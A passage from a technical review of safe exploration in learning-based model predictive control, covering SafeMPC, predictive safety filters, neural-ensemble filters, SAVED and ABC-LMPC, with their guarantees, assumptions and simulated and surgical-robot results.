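where the feedback rules must also keep every possible action within the machine's limits. The last condition applies the terminal constraint to the whole final ellipsoid. The constraint set and the safe set have flat faces in this method, so checking them is easy. For each face, the planner adds the ellipsoid's reach in that direction to the position of its centre.

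### A guarantee without recursive feasibility

The shifting argument, which extends the old plan by one backup action, can fail here. The planner must recompute its ellipsoids, and it may find no action guaranteed to bring the entire last ellipsoid back into S. The 2019 paper also allows the system to leave S under the backup policy, as long as it never leaves the constraint set. Koller and colleagues therefore don't claim recursive feasibility without further assumptions.

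The agent keeps its last successful plan in case it can't find a new one. At every step, it looks for a new plan and, if it finds one, carries out the first action. Otherwise, it carries out the next action of the last successful plan. When that plan runs out, it switches to the backup policy until it finds a new plan.

By their theorem, if a system starts in S, then with probability at least 1−δ it obeys its constraints on states and actions at every step for as long as it operates. When the error bars hold, a new plan is safe because its ellipsoids contain the true trajectory, and an old plan remains safe for the same reason even after the agent updates its model. The old plan also ends in S, where the backup policy takes over.

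If the error bars are right, every plan is safe, so δ limits the chance of even one violation over the entire run. The probability of failure therefore doesn't build up over time, the way it would for a robot with a 1% risk at every step. If B is too small, however, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

### A second plan for the task

The ellipsoids are designed to cover the worst case, so they are a poor guide to how well an action will serve the task. Checking safety and planning for task performance also need different horizons. A racing driver has to look only a short way ahead to know whether braking would still work, but has to consider the speed after a bend to choose the best line through it.

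The 2019 version of SafeMPC makes two plans at once. The safety plan covers T steps using ellipsoids and must end in S. The performance plan covers H steps, usually more than T, and uses ordinary probabilistic predictions to minimise the expected cost. It doesn't have to be safe, but both plans must begin with the same action. The agent takes the action that looks best for the task among those that still let it return to safety.

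A simpler design would choose the best action for the task first and then replace it with the nearest safe one. Koller and colleagues use a small example to show how this can fail. The state is an integer, and the agent starts at 0 and can move by −1, 0 or 1 at each step. The reward is 2 at state −1, 1 at state 1, and 0 everywhere else, but negative states are forbidden.

The best action for the task is to move to −1, which is forbidden. The nearest safe action is to stay at 0. The agent faces the same choice at every step, so it stays there forever and earns nothing. An agent that plans for the task and the safety constraint together moves to 1, the best state it can safely reach. In this example the safety rule forbids only one move, and nearly all the lost performance comes from how the agent picks a replacement. A long horizon doesn't help the simpler design, because its task planner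 ignores the constraint.

### Tests on a pendulum and a cart-pole

In the first tests, the agent only had to learn as much as possible about a simulated inverted pendulum without letting it fall. The agent began with 25 measurements from inside the safe set. Koller and colleagues first let it choose any starting state for each measurement if it could find a plan back to the safe set from there. They compared safety horizons of one to five steps over 300 measurements.

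A safety horizon of four steps worked best. With a horizon of one, the agent could go only one step outside the safe set, and it soon had little left to learn. A longer horizon makes more states reachable in principle, but the agent has to be sure about more steps. With a horizon of five, the error bounds often made the last ellipsoid too large to fit in the safe set, so the agent had to be conservative and reject plans that might have been safe, particularly at the start when it had little data.

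In a second experiment, the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets. A safety horizon of four was again the best, and five was slightly worse. Horizons of three and four gave similar results after 50 steps, but by 200 steps the agent with a horizon of four had learned much more. This suggests that the best safety horizon grows as the model improves, and Koller and colleagues propose adjusting it during operation. Adding a performance plan helped at every safety horizon except one.

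The second system was a simulated cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole while moving along a rail. The cart had to travel from −2 to 2.6 without passing the end of the rail at 3 or letting the pole hit the floor. Each agent made eight attempts of 50 steps, updating its model after each attempt, and the whole experiment ran six times.

Koller and colleagues compared SafeMPC with a baseline that lacked the safety plan and its terminal constraint. The baseline kept the performance plan and used approximate chance constraints to keep it within the limits. SafeMPC used a safety horizon of two steps. The costs below are from the last attempt and are averaged over successful attempts only.

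| Performance horizon H | Failures without safety plan | Cost without safety plan | Failures with SafeMPC | Cost with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

With H = 5 the baseline nearly always crashed, apparently because it did not account for danger beyond its last step. It failed less often with a longer horizon, but failures rose again between 10 and 15 steps. Koller and colleagues attribute those failures to the planner finding no permitted plan and having no backup plan.

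How much safety reduced performance depended heavily on the performance horizon. SafeMPC's cost was about four times the baseline's at H = 10 but only 7% higher at H = 15. Without a performance plan, it found no reasonable way to do the task. Longer safety plans of three or four steps made performance vary more between attempts, perhaps because they allowed more aggressive moves from which the agent then had to recover.

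The percentages correspond to 42, 5 and 9 failures in 48 attempts. The difference from SafeMPC is clear at H = 5, but a true failure rate of a few percent could still produce no failures in 48 attempts.

More importantly, the experiments didn't meet the theorem's conditions. They fixed β at 2, following Berkenkamp and colleagues, instead of using the theoretical value. They also derived the backup controllers from the true system, which a real agent wouldn't know, and based the pendulum's safe set on its true region of attraction. The results show that a safety plan with a fallback is useful when a good backup policy is available. Whether an agent could obtain that policy from an inaccurate model remains untested, as does whether a version that met the theorem's conditions would leave the agent enough freedom to complete the task.

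*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires less initial knowledge, only a linear approximation of the process that some feedback controller can stabilise. A Gaussian process learns the nonlinear part during operation. The paper gives theoretical safety guarantees and tests the method in simulation.

### Handling more data

The computing time of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice the data takes about eight times as long. For this reason, Koller and colleagues kept only the most informative measurements, at most 150. Faster approximations have existed for years, but they have lacked the error bounds that the safety proofs require, which must hold at every state and action at once.

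Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, derived such a bound for one approximation. They represent g as a weighted sum of sine and cosine waves with fixed frequencies. Learning then means estimating one weight for each wave, and the size of that problem doesn't grow with the data. Write Pg for the part of g that the chosen waves can represent. With probability at least 1−δ,

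> |g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ |g(z) − Pg(z)| + β σ(z)

for every z and any number of measurements. The first term on the right covers what the waves leave out, and β also has an extra term for the effect of the omission on the fitted weights. Both shrink as the designer adds waves. For one widely used smooth kernel, Jagdt and colleagues give an explicit formula for the omission.

Their β depends on the data the agent has collected, so it typically gives less cautious bounds than the formula used for SafeMPC, which allows for the most informative data the agent could have collected. In a learning-based MPC scheme, the approximation explored about as well as an exact Gaussian process and needed less computation when there was a lot of data. It still requires B, the limit on how complex g can be.

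### Guaranteed exploration without resets

SafeMPC's theorem doesn't guarantee how much the agent will learn, since an agent that ran its backup policy forever would satisfy it. The exploration theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues covers learning, but it assumes that the agent can reach the states it chooses to measure, which isn't guaranteed when the dynamics are unknown. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that an agent can learn enough in a single continuous run, without being reset to a starting state.

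The agent keeps a set of plausible models, containing every dynamics function that fits within the latest error bars and all earlier ones. The set can therefore shrink but never grow. This also restores recursive feasibility, because a plan that was safe for every model in an earlier set is still safe for every model in the current one, and the agent can extend it with backup actions.

The agent is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about learning. Its plan must obey the constraints and end in the safe set under every plausible model. The plan must also reach a state and action where the uncertainty is above a threshold, but only under one plausible model. The agent then carries out the plan, and there are two possibilities:

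- The system stays close to the path that the optimistic model predicted. It then passes near the uncertain state and collects the measurement it was looking for.
- The system departs from that path. The model must then have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent has measured the error.

It learns something in both cases. When no safe plan can reach an uncertain state under any plausible model, it stops exploring.

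The theorem assumes, as before, that the dynamics are smooth, with a known limit B, and here it also assumes a known bound on the noise at each step. The agent must start in a safe set where the backup policy works for every plausible model, with some margin. It must also be able to steer between any two states in that set within a fixed number of steps. The total information available from measurements must grow slowly enough with their number, as it does for common kernels on bounded regions.

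Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent obeys its constraints at every step and finishes exploring after a finite number of plans. By then, its error bars are tight enough for it to confirm the safety of essentially every policy that keeps a chosen margin ε from the constraints, returns to the safe set within the horizon and can be reached through other safe policies. The number of plans needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error takes at least four times as many plans. Noise also sets a lower limit on ε.

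Requiring that a policy be reachable through other safe policies excludes some good behaviour. For example, a car might be able to stop before a gap in the road or clear it at high speed, but fall in at any speed between. An agent that increases its speed gradually can never confirm that the jump is safe without risking a fall, so no method of this kind is guaranteed to find it.

An agent with one task doesn't need to learn the dynamics everywhere, so a second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as much as the task requires. It stops when the highest reward possible under any plausible model is close to the reward it can guarantee under all of them, because more learning could then bring little benefit. Until then, it looks for informative measurements that are also useful for the task. It always keeps a safe route back to the safe set but doesn't have to take it between measurements. Prajapat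 and colleagues prove that SageDynX also finishes in finite time, with a policy whose reward is within a fixed multiple of ε of the best available. This second theorem requires the agent to know the dynamics inside the safe set accurately from the start.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a pendulum, a drone flying a heart-shaped path in wind, and a car following an oval track. They measured performance by *regret*, the accumulated shortfall compared with an agent that knew the true dynamics. On the track, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored at random for the first 1,000 steps. The drone strayed from the ideal path at first, then followed it closely. They saw no constraint violations in the drone and car tests.

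The experiments used shortcuts, as SafeMPC's did. The agent can't check a plan against infinitely many models, so it checked a random sample of 50 for the pendulum and 15 for the drone and car. The theory requires a safety margin to make up for the models the sample misses. Prajapat and colleagues left the margin out and adjusted the sample size until the coverage seemed good enough. The agent also had to learn only the weights of 21 preset functions for the drone and nine for the car, which is much easier than learning an arbitrary dynamics function.

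They note that planning for the worst possible noise may be too cautious, and that the guarantee on reward covers only a finite horizon, although the safety guarantee has no time limit. The horizon is also a problem for the exploration proof, which has to bound how far the system can stray from its predicted path. If each step can multiply an existing deviation by L, a one-step error of e can grow to (1 + L + … + L^(H−1))e after H steps. Over the 31-step horizon used in the tests, the error can grow to 31 times its original size if L = 1, and to about 1,400 times if L = 1.2. In the second case, the agent would have to learn the dynamics to an accuracy that noise may make impossible.

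## Checking another policy's actions by planning a way back (from 2018)

SafeMPC plans for the task and for safety together, so a designer has to build the whole agent around its planner. Many reinforcement learning methods instead train a *policy*, usually a neural network that turns each state directly into an action, and the most popular of them can't enforce limits on states. A *safety filter* changes another policy's action only when that action would endanger safety. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) builds one from MPC. The policy proposes an action, and a planner looks for a backup plan that starts with that action and leads to a known safe set. If such a plan exists, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the planner substitutes the nearest action that has such a plan.

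### The optimisation problem

Write a′ for the proposed action and Z for the state-action pairs where the model is accurate. From the current state s(0), the *predictive safety filter* searches for the actions a(0), …, a(H−1) that

> minimise ‖a(0) − a′‖
>
> subject to s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)), s(k) in C, a(k) in A and (s(k), a(k)) in Z for k = 0, …, H−1, and s(H) in S.

The system carries out a(0), and the filter solves the problem again for the policy's next proposal. The objective no longer includes the task cost, and it doesn't depend on the other H−1 actions, which are planned only to ensure that there is a way back.

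Suppose a policy for the braking car always proposes accelerating, and the filter plans three steps ahead with the parked states as S. At (4, 3) the only permitted plan is to brake three times, so the filter brakes. At (0, 2) it replaces accelerating with coasting, because a car at speed 3 needs three more steps to park and the plan has only two left. With a four-step horizon, it would let the car accelerate. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that S can be small and simple because planning enlarges the region in which the filter can certify safety. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the problem is nonconvex if the dynamics are nonlinear. *Model predictive shielding* is a simpler variant that avoids this optimisation. It simulates one fixed backup policy from the next state and accepts the proposal if that policy would keep the system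 safe.

As in SafeMPC, S doesn't have to be control invariant, so the filter can find a plan at one step and none at the next. It then tries a horizon of H−1, for which the rest of the previous plan is a solution if the model is exact. If the full problem has no solution one step later either, it tries H−2, and so on. By the time the horizon reaches zero, the system is in S, and the backup policy takes over. SafeMPC carries out the rest of the old plan instead, but solving a shorter problem is as safe and can stay closer to the actions the policy proposes.

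### The guarantee with a learned model

With a learned model, the filter plans using the best estimate of the dynamics and leaves room for error. It tightens every limit by a fraction that grows along the plan. At step i the fraction is

> ε(i) = ε (1 + √ρ + … + (√ρ)^(i−1)).

The designer chooses ε. ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly a feedback controller can bring the system back to a planned path. The filter also replaces Z with a condition on the model's error bars. At every planned state and action, the plausible errors must be smaller than a limit γ, which also tightens along the plan.

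This tightening can be severe. In one of the tests below, with ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.999 and a horizon of 50 steps, the formula narrows the limits to half their original width after 25 steps and to 1% of it by the end. A longer horizon gives the system more time to return to S but tightens the limits further.

The safety theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The backup policy keeps the real system within its limits from every state in S.
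- A feedback controller exists that can return the system to any nearby planned path at the rate ρ describes. The filter never has to compute this controller.
- With probability at least p, the true model error lies within the error bars at every step. The error bars must also change slowly enough between neighbouring states, compared with ε.

If γ is small enough and the filter finds a plan at the start, then with probability at least p the system stays within its limits on states and actions at every step, whatever the policy proposes. This is a joint chance constraint on the whole run, like SafeMPC's.

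The theorem shows that a suitable γ exists, but it is hard to compute, so Wabersich and Zeilinger choose the settings by trial. They draw many plausible systems from the learned model, simulate the filter on each and check that none breaks a limit. If γ is too small for the available data, the filter cannot find a plan at the start, and the designer has to collect more data or accept a lower p.

Small departures from the assumptions can also leave the filter without a plan during operation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) added a recovery mechanism for this case in *Predictive control barrier functions*. It replaces the hard limits with penalties, so a solution always exists, and they prove that it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

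### Tests on a pendulum and a drone

Both tests of the 2018 filter were simulations. In the first, a policy had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright without letting it tip more than 10 degrees past the top. The policy applied full torque one way, then the other, then none, and had 120 attempts to learn the two switching times. Without the filter, it learned the swing-up but far exceeded the angle limits. A filter that started with 10 measurements from near the bottom kept the movements cautious. When Wabersich and Zeilinger refined its model with the 18,000 measurements from that experiment, the filter allowed a complete swing-up. The early caution therefore came from a lack of data. The learning problem was easy, though, because the model already contained the right mathematical terms and only their eight coefficients were unknown.

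The second test used a drone whose model had ten state variables. The drone started at a height of 3.5 metres and had to approach a landing point at 0.2 metres quickly, without going below 0.175 metres or moving vertically faster than 1 m/s. The safe set was every height above 1.5 metres, so near the ground the filter always needed a plan for climbing back up. The model came from 60 seconds of random manoeuvres at a safe altitude. The drone repeatedly hit the ground during 240 attempts without the filter, but broke no limits in 240 attempts with it. The final policy never needed correcting, partly because the training objective heavily penalised any action that the filter had to change.

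### Filtering or constrained planning

A filter doesn't depend on the task, so the same one can serve any policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that it could also supervise a person learning to drive. The filter only has to keep the system safe, which is usually easier than controlling it well, while a planner with the constraint built in has to do both.

The filter's weakness is its objective, because the safe action nearest to the policy's choice may be a poor one for the task, as it was for the agent stuck at 0 on the integer line. Suppose a policy steers a car straight at a parked truck, which the car could avoid by steering 9 degrees right or 10 degrees left. The filter steers right because that is the smaller change, even if the road on the right is a dead end. A constrained planner would compare the outcomes of both turns.

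Filters can also reject actions that the policy would have followed up safely. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The filter checks whether the backup manoeuvre would work after the proposed action, not what the policy would do next. The braking car's filter rejected acceleration at (0, 2) for a similar reason. The car had plenty of room to stop, but could not stop within the filter's three steps.

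One reply is to train the policy with the filter in place. The filter becomes part of the environment, and the policy learns from the results of the corrected actions. On the integer line, proposing −1 would earn nothing and proposing 1 would earn a reward, so the agent would learn to propose 1. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) adds that the policy trains on the same filtered system it will later control, and that the filter can also prevent violations during training.

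*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not stop an agent from learning an optimal policy among those that obey the constraints. Any behaviour that the filter would not change is still available to the policy, so the best filtered policy is at least as good as the best policy that never triggers the filter. But training can't recover actions that the filter wrongly forbids. For example, with a three-step horizon and the parked states as S, the braking car would never accelerate beyond speed 2, however long it trained.

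In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy for a drifting vehicle learned faster and earned more reward on average when trained with a predictive filter than without one. The filter made large corrections at first and fewer as the policy improved. Wabersich and Zeilinger penalised corrections to encourage this, but the penalty may not be necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes training competing robots inside safety filters with no extra reward terms for overrides.

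### Neural ensembles in place of a known model

The 2018 filter used models with a few well-chosen terms. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer et al., 2024) replaced them with an ensemble of five neural networks that each predict the next state and the size of the noise. It also used these networks to train the policy, partly through short simulated runs.

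Each network i predicts its own sequence of ellipsoids Rᵢ(0), …, Rᵢ(H), and one plan has to satisfy all five:

> minimise ‖a(0) − a′‖²
>
> subject to Rᵢ(0) containing only s(0), Rᵢ(k+1) following from Rᵢ(k) and a(k) under network i, Rᵢ(k) inside C for k = 0, …, H, and Rᵢ(H) inside S, for every i.

As in SafeMPC, the plan includes feedback corrections, and the actions must leave room for them. Unlike in SafeMPC, the ellipsoids don't account for the error of treating a curved function as a straight line. The method relies on disagreement between the networks to show where the model is inaccurate.

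Training starts with 8,000 steps of data from a safe but low-performing controller, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 steps a second. This data contains no accidents, whereas two of the rival methods needed examples of violations. The safe set is initially the region where runs begin. It then grows to the convex hull of all states from which the filter has found a plan. This growth lags by several training rounds so that the planner can't immediately exploit a mistaken model.

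Gronauer and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a cart-pole, reaching with a two-joint arm and flying a drone with 12 state variables. They compared it with five safe reinforcement learning methods, with five training runs for each. The filter had markedly fewer violations overall, although a method that corrects actions with a learned safety layer did about as well on the drone. Lagrangian TRPO, which weighs reward against expected violations, had the highest reward. The filtered policy came close to that reward on the cart-pole and the drone but was further below it on the pendulum and the arm.

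Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20%, to each network cut violations about tenfold without reducing reward. The pendulum then had no violations and the drone almost none.

The fallback argument from the original guarantee still holds, but the probability bound does not. If the backup policy works, the system starts in a true safe set, every plan ends in one and the ensemble captures the real trajectory, then the system always has either a new plan or the rest of an old one followed by the backup policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger could derive error bars at a stated confidence from a statistical model of the right form. Gronauer and colleagues instead have to assume that the real trajectory stays within or between the networks' predictions, which they call a very strong assumption. Their growing safe set is also only an estimate, because it is a convex hull and the dynamics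 are nonlinear, so a plan may end in a state from which the backup policy fails.

The filter also failed to find a plan more often than expected from the theory. It failed in at most 2% of steps in most tasks, but in about 39% in the worst case on the arm. After H failures in a row, the filter replaced its hard limits with penalties.

Computing time is another obstacle. On the pendulum, one decision took 0.12 seconds with a three-step horizon, 0.68 seconds with five steps and 7.9 seconds with ten. A drone that acts 50 times a second has 0.02 seconds for each decision. Larger networks are slower, so the networks used had at most 20 neurons in each hidden layer.

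### Keeping plans where the networks agree

An ensemble can fail when a planner finds a route through states where the networks have little data and happen to predict a safe outcome. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, attribute frequent failures of the 2024 filter to this. Their own filter, UPSi, brings back an explicit version of the region Z. For each state variable, it computes

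> certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance),

where the noise is randomness in the system itself and the disagreement is the spread between the networks' average predictions. If the two variances are equal, certainty is 0.5, and if the disagreement variance is nine times larger, it is 0.1. The average over all state variables must stay above a threshold throughout the plan.

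Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that UPSi's ellipsoids contain every state the system could reach if the networks are unbiased and don't underestimate the noise wherever certainty is high. The proof also requires known limits on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics can change. In a cart-pole test with these limits known and well-trained networks, all 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids.

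UPSi had fewer violations than the 2024 filter on the pendulum, cart-pole and drone tasks, with eight training runs each. The improvement was clearest on the cart-pole and the drone. UPSi's reward matched that of the 2024 filter and of two standard methods with no filter. This is strong evidence that a predictive filter with neural networks need not reduce performance much, at least on these benchmarks.

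However, the version that produced these results had no formal guarantee. It left out the feedback corrections, the allowance for curved dynamics and the margin around the region of high certainty, and it estimated its safe set from samples. Solving the problem is still too slow for real-time use, and Frauenknecht and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

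## Safe sets learned from past successes (2019 to 2021)

A predictive filter needs a safe set, or at least a safe controller to collect its first data. Learning MPC builds its safe set from earlier successful runs, but its proofs require the dynamics to be known exactly. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators combined stored successful runs with neural networks to extend this approach to robots with unknown dynamics.

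In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) considered tasks that a robot repeats, such as assembly or suturing. Each attempt starts in roughly the same state and has the same known goal region. A user supplies a test for whether a state breaks a rule, along with a few dozen demonstrations that finish the task without breaking any rules. The demonstrations can be slow and clumsy.

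The task cost is 1 for every step outside the goal and 0 inside it, so the total cost is the number of steps the robot needs to reach the goal. This cost is easy to specify, but when the goal can't be reached within H steps, every H-step plan has a cost of exactly H, so the planner can't use it to choose between them.

### Three models from a few demonstrations

SAVED trains three models on the demonstrations and updates them as the robot gains experience. Its dynamics model is the ensemble of five neural networks that Chua and colleagues developed. Each network trains on a different random resample of the data, so their predictions tend to differ where data is scarce.

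A second ensemble of five networks estimates the task value function Q. It first learns how many steps remained at each point of the demonstrations. After later attempts, it is trained to predict c(s, a) + Q(s′), the cost of one step plus the current estimate for the next state s′. This updates Q as the planner improves.

The third model replaces the sampled safe set of learning MPC. That set consists of separate points, which a noisy robot would almost never reach exactly. SAVED instead fits a density model to these points to estimate how concentrated past successes are around each state. It uses a *top-hat kernel*, which spreads each stored state evenly over a ball of radius α and adds nothing outside it. A state counts as safe if its density is above zero, so the safe set S contains every state within distance α of a stored one. Thananjeyan and colleagues considered this a reasonable approximation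 for their tasks, which had fewer than 17 state variables.

### Testing plans by simulation

From the current state s(0), SAVED searches for the actions a(0), …, a(H−1) that

> minimise the expected value of c(s(0), a(0)) + … + c(s(H−1), a(H−1)) + Q(s(H))
>
> subject to s(k+1) following from s(k) and a(k) under the learned model for k = 0, …, H−1, s(H) in S, and s(0), …, s(H) all in C with probability at least 1−δ.

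The last condition is a chance constraint on the whole plan, and δ is the risk that the designer accepts. No simple formula gives this probability for an ensemble of neural networks, so SAVED estimates it by repeated simulation within CEM:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences.
2. Simulate each sequence several times. Each simulation, or *rollout*, has its own random noise and follows a slightly different path.
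3. Discard the sequence if more than a fraction δ of its rollouts leave C.
4. Discard it as well if even one rollout ends outside S.
5. Rank the remaining sequences by average cost, fit the sampling distribution to the best ones and draw again.

The terminal constraint is stricter than the chance constraint when δ is above zero. Thananjeyan and colleagues set δ to 0.2 on a surgical robot. A plan could then pass even if a fifth of its rollouts broke a limit, but every rollout had to end close to a past success.

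Unlike SafeMPC's theorem, the chance constraint does not limit the probability of a violation over an entire run. It applies to each plan separately, so at every step a robot can accept a new plan with a 20% risk of violation.

### Leaving the safe set and coming back

Only the last state of a plan has to lie in S, so the robot can pass through states it has never visited. The parking car did this under learning MPC when it accelerated to (1, 2), planning to brake to a stored state. Once at (1, 2), it found another way back and coasted instead of braking. A robot can keep postponing its return to S as long as it has a plan that ends there.

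If an attempt reaches the goal, SAVED adds every state from that attempt to the safe set, and later plans can end in any of them. It adds nothing from failed attempts. It can also delete very old states, because the current policy may no longer be able to finish the task from them.

The set therefore spreads outward from the demonstrated route, which keeps the robot near familiar states but makes a completely different route hard to discover.

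### Risky plans that pass

A dangerous plan can pass a simulated test by luck. Suppose the planner allows no violations and simulates each plan 20 times, the number Chua and colleagues used. If the rollouts are independent, a plan with a 10% risk under the learned model passes with probability

> 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

In a batch of 400 such plans, about 49 would pass. Reducing the expected number of passes below one would take 57 rollouts per plan. Smaller risks are much harder to detect. A plan with a 1% risk passes 82% of the time, and the same target for 400 of these plans would take about 600 rollouts per plan.

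Allowing some violations weakens the test further. With δ = 0.2, a plan passes if at most 4 of its 20 rollouts break a limit, so a plan with a 30% risk passes about 24% of the time. CEM then ranks the passing plans by cost. A path that cuts close to an obstacle is often both short and risky, so plans that passed by luck may well rank near the top.

In SAVED, each rollout uses a single network from start to finish, so the rollouts may not be independent. If the planner divides 20 rollouts evenly among five networks, each network handles four. Suppose one network predicts a collision half the time and the other four never do. The average risk is still 10%, but the plan passes with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Disagreement between the networks therefore makes the test stricter. If all five networks make the same mistake, however, adding rollouts does not correct it.

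Replanning gives some protection because the robot carries out only the first action of each plan, then tests its next plan with new rollouts. The planner therefore checks a risk near the end of a plan several more times before the robot reaches it. Replanning doesn't help if the first action leads to a state with no safe way out, so the planner also needs the terminal constraint.

### SAVED in simulation and on a surgical robot

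Thananjeyan and colleagues first tested SAVED on a simulated point mass that had to reach a small goal despite random disturbances. Three of the four versions of the task had a large obstacle in the way. SAVED planned 15 steps ahead and started with 50 or 100 demonstrations of a deliberately inefficient route. It never violated a constraint, and its success rate over 100 attempts was higher than those of two model-free methods given the same demonstrations and 10,000 attempts.

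With the terminal constraint removed and the rest of the method unchanged, the agent could still complete the tasks, but its success rate was much lower, especially with obstacles. A likely reason is that plans could then end in unfamiliar states where Q was wrong.

If the radius α was too small, the robot could barely explore and failed to make progress, but if it was too large, the robot entered unsafe states early in training. Raising δ led to many more collisions.

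The experiments also suggest that the safe set can make it harder to find the best route. In one version of the task, a narrow channel ran through the obstacle. Thananjeyan and colleagues expected SAVED to have difficulty finding the optimal solution there, because its paths can only improve gradually. A planner that had no safe set but was given the distance to the goal found a better solution. It also did better when there was no obstacle, so its extra information may account for some of the difference.

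The terminal constraint didn't improve performance on a simulated reaching task, probably because the task was easy. On a task of picking up a block and moving it to a target, the constraint made learning more stable. The two model-free methods eventually outperformed SAVED on the block task, but they took far more attempts.

The most demanding test used a da Vinci surgical robot, whose cable-driven arms are hard to control precisely. To tie a knot, one arm wrapped a thread around the other, which followed a fixed script. SAVED controlled the wrapping arm and had to keep it within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths. It started with 100 demonstrations and planned 10 steps ahead.

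SAVED succeeded in over 75% of its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour, while the other methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. It occasionally violated the constraint during this training. Afterwards it tied the knot in all 20 trials, with an average cost of 21.9, compared with 34 for the demonstrations. Twenty trials is a small sample, though, and a robot that fails 14% of the time would still succeed in all of them about 5% of the time.

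One of the unsuccessful methods was a planner with the same kind of dynamics model and chance constraint but no safe set or task value function. It had to plan 20 steps ahead on the knot and 30 steps ahead on a related task, tracing a figure of eight inside a narrow tube. On the figure of eight, it violated the constraint in nearly every attempt. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that CEM rarely drew a long sequence that stayed inside the tube. For example, if each step of a random sequence stayed inside with probability 0.8, a batch of 400 ten-step sequences would contain on average about 43 that stayed inside throughout, while a batch of 400 thirty-step sequences would contain about 0.5.

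Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, identifies this as a general weakness of sampling planners. A planner that rejects unsafe sequences may find no safe one in any finite batch, while one that penalises them may still select an unsafe one with a high enough predicted reward.

### A theorem for noisy nonlinear systems

SAVED had no safety guarantee. Later in 2020, *ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues) proved guarantees for a similar controller under ideal conditions. Earlier guarantees for learning MPC covered linear systems with disturbances and nonlinear systems without them. The new theorem covers nonlinear systems with disturbances if the next state is f(s, a, w), where f is a known function and w is a random disturbance from a known, bounded distribution.

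As in robust learning MPC, the planner chooses feedback rules, and after each run the safe set gains every state that the disturbances could have produced. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost among those that obey the constraints and end in the safe set under every possible sequence of disturbances. Q(s) is the expected remaining cost under the best earlier policy from s.

The theorem also assumes that some policy can keep the system in the goal region whatever disturbances occur. The task cost must be zero inside that region and at least some ε > 0 outside it. Any initial controller the designer supplies must obey the constraints and reach the goal.

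Given a start from which the planner has a permitted plan, Thananjeyan and colleagues prove the following:

- The planner has a permitted plan at every later step, so the system never violates a constraint.
- The probability that the system is outside the goal region falls to zero over time.
- The expected cost from a given start never rises from one iteration to the next.
- The set of permitted starting states never shrinks.

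The proof extends the shifting argument. When the old plan ends, an earlier policy can take over whatever the disturbances have been. The expected cost of the best plan therefore falls at every step by at least the cost just paid. If the first plan has expected cost J and P(t) is the probability of being outside the goal region at step t, then

> ε (P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + …) ≤ J.

The sum can stay below J/ε only if P(t) falls to zero. If every step outside the goal has a cost of 1, as in SAVED, J also bounds the expected number of those steps.

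The theorem requires the controller to solve its planning problem exactly, which Thananjeyan and colleagues say is typically intractable. Their practical version runs the current policy five times and builds the safe set from balls around the visited states. They acknowledge that the sampled set isn't robust control invariant. For example, if a dangerous pattern of disturbances occurs in 10% of runs, the chance that none of the five runs includes it is 0.59. The practical version also searches with CEM, using 400 sequences a round on two of its three tasks, and replaces the hard constraints with large penalties.

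### Moving the starting state

Learning MPC can only begin where it already has a plan that leads to the safe set. ABC-LMPC enlarges this region towards a new starting state:

1. Choose a stored state close to the desired start.
2. From there, plan an excursion that moves towards the desired start and returns to the safe set under every disturbance.
3. Start the next run from one of the last H states of the excursion, where the controller has a way back within its planning horizon.
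4. Do the task from that state, update the safe set and repeat.

In a simulated navigation test, the demonstrations began 25 units from the goal and the desired start was 70 units away. The starting distance grew to about 42 units after four iterations, 54 after eight and 70 after sixteen, with no constraint violations. With demonstrations from the original start alone, the controller never completed the task from the desired start in 30 iterations.

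After 20 iterations, ABC-LMPC took 29.4 steps on average from the new starting position. SAVED, which had 100 demonstrations from that position, took 21 steps in its best run. On a second version of the task, ABC-LMPC averaged 22.4 steps and SAVED's best run took 23. Expanding the safe set can therefore sometimes replace new demonstrations without much loss of performance.

ABC-LMPC started a pendulum task without demonstrations. It began with a goal region around the hanging position and gradually extended its starting states upward. Once the starting states were close enough to upright, Thananjeyan and colleagues switched the goal to the upright region, and by iteration 18 the controller could keep the pendulum there. The controller could reuse its data because any earlier run that passes through a new goal region is also an example of how to reach it.

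The excursions require a route from the goal back towards the desired start, and that route must also allow a safe return. Such a route may not exist. For example, a vehicle may be able to drive down a slippery hill but not back up it.

### Safe sets from camera images

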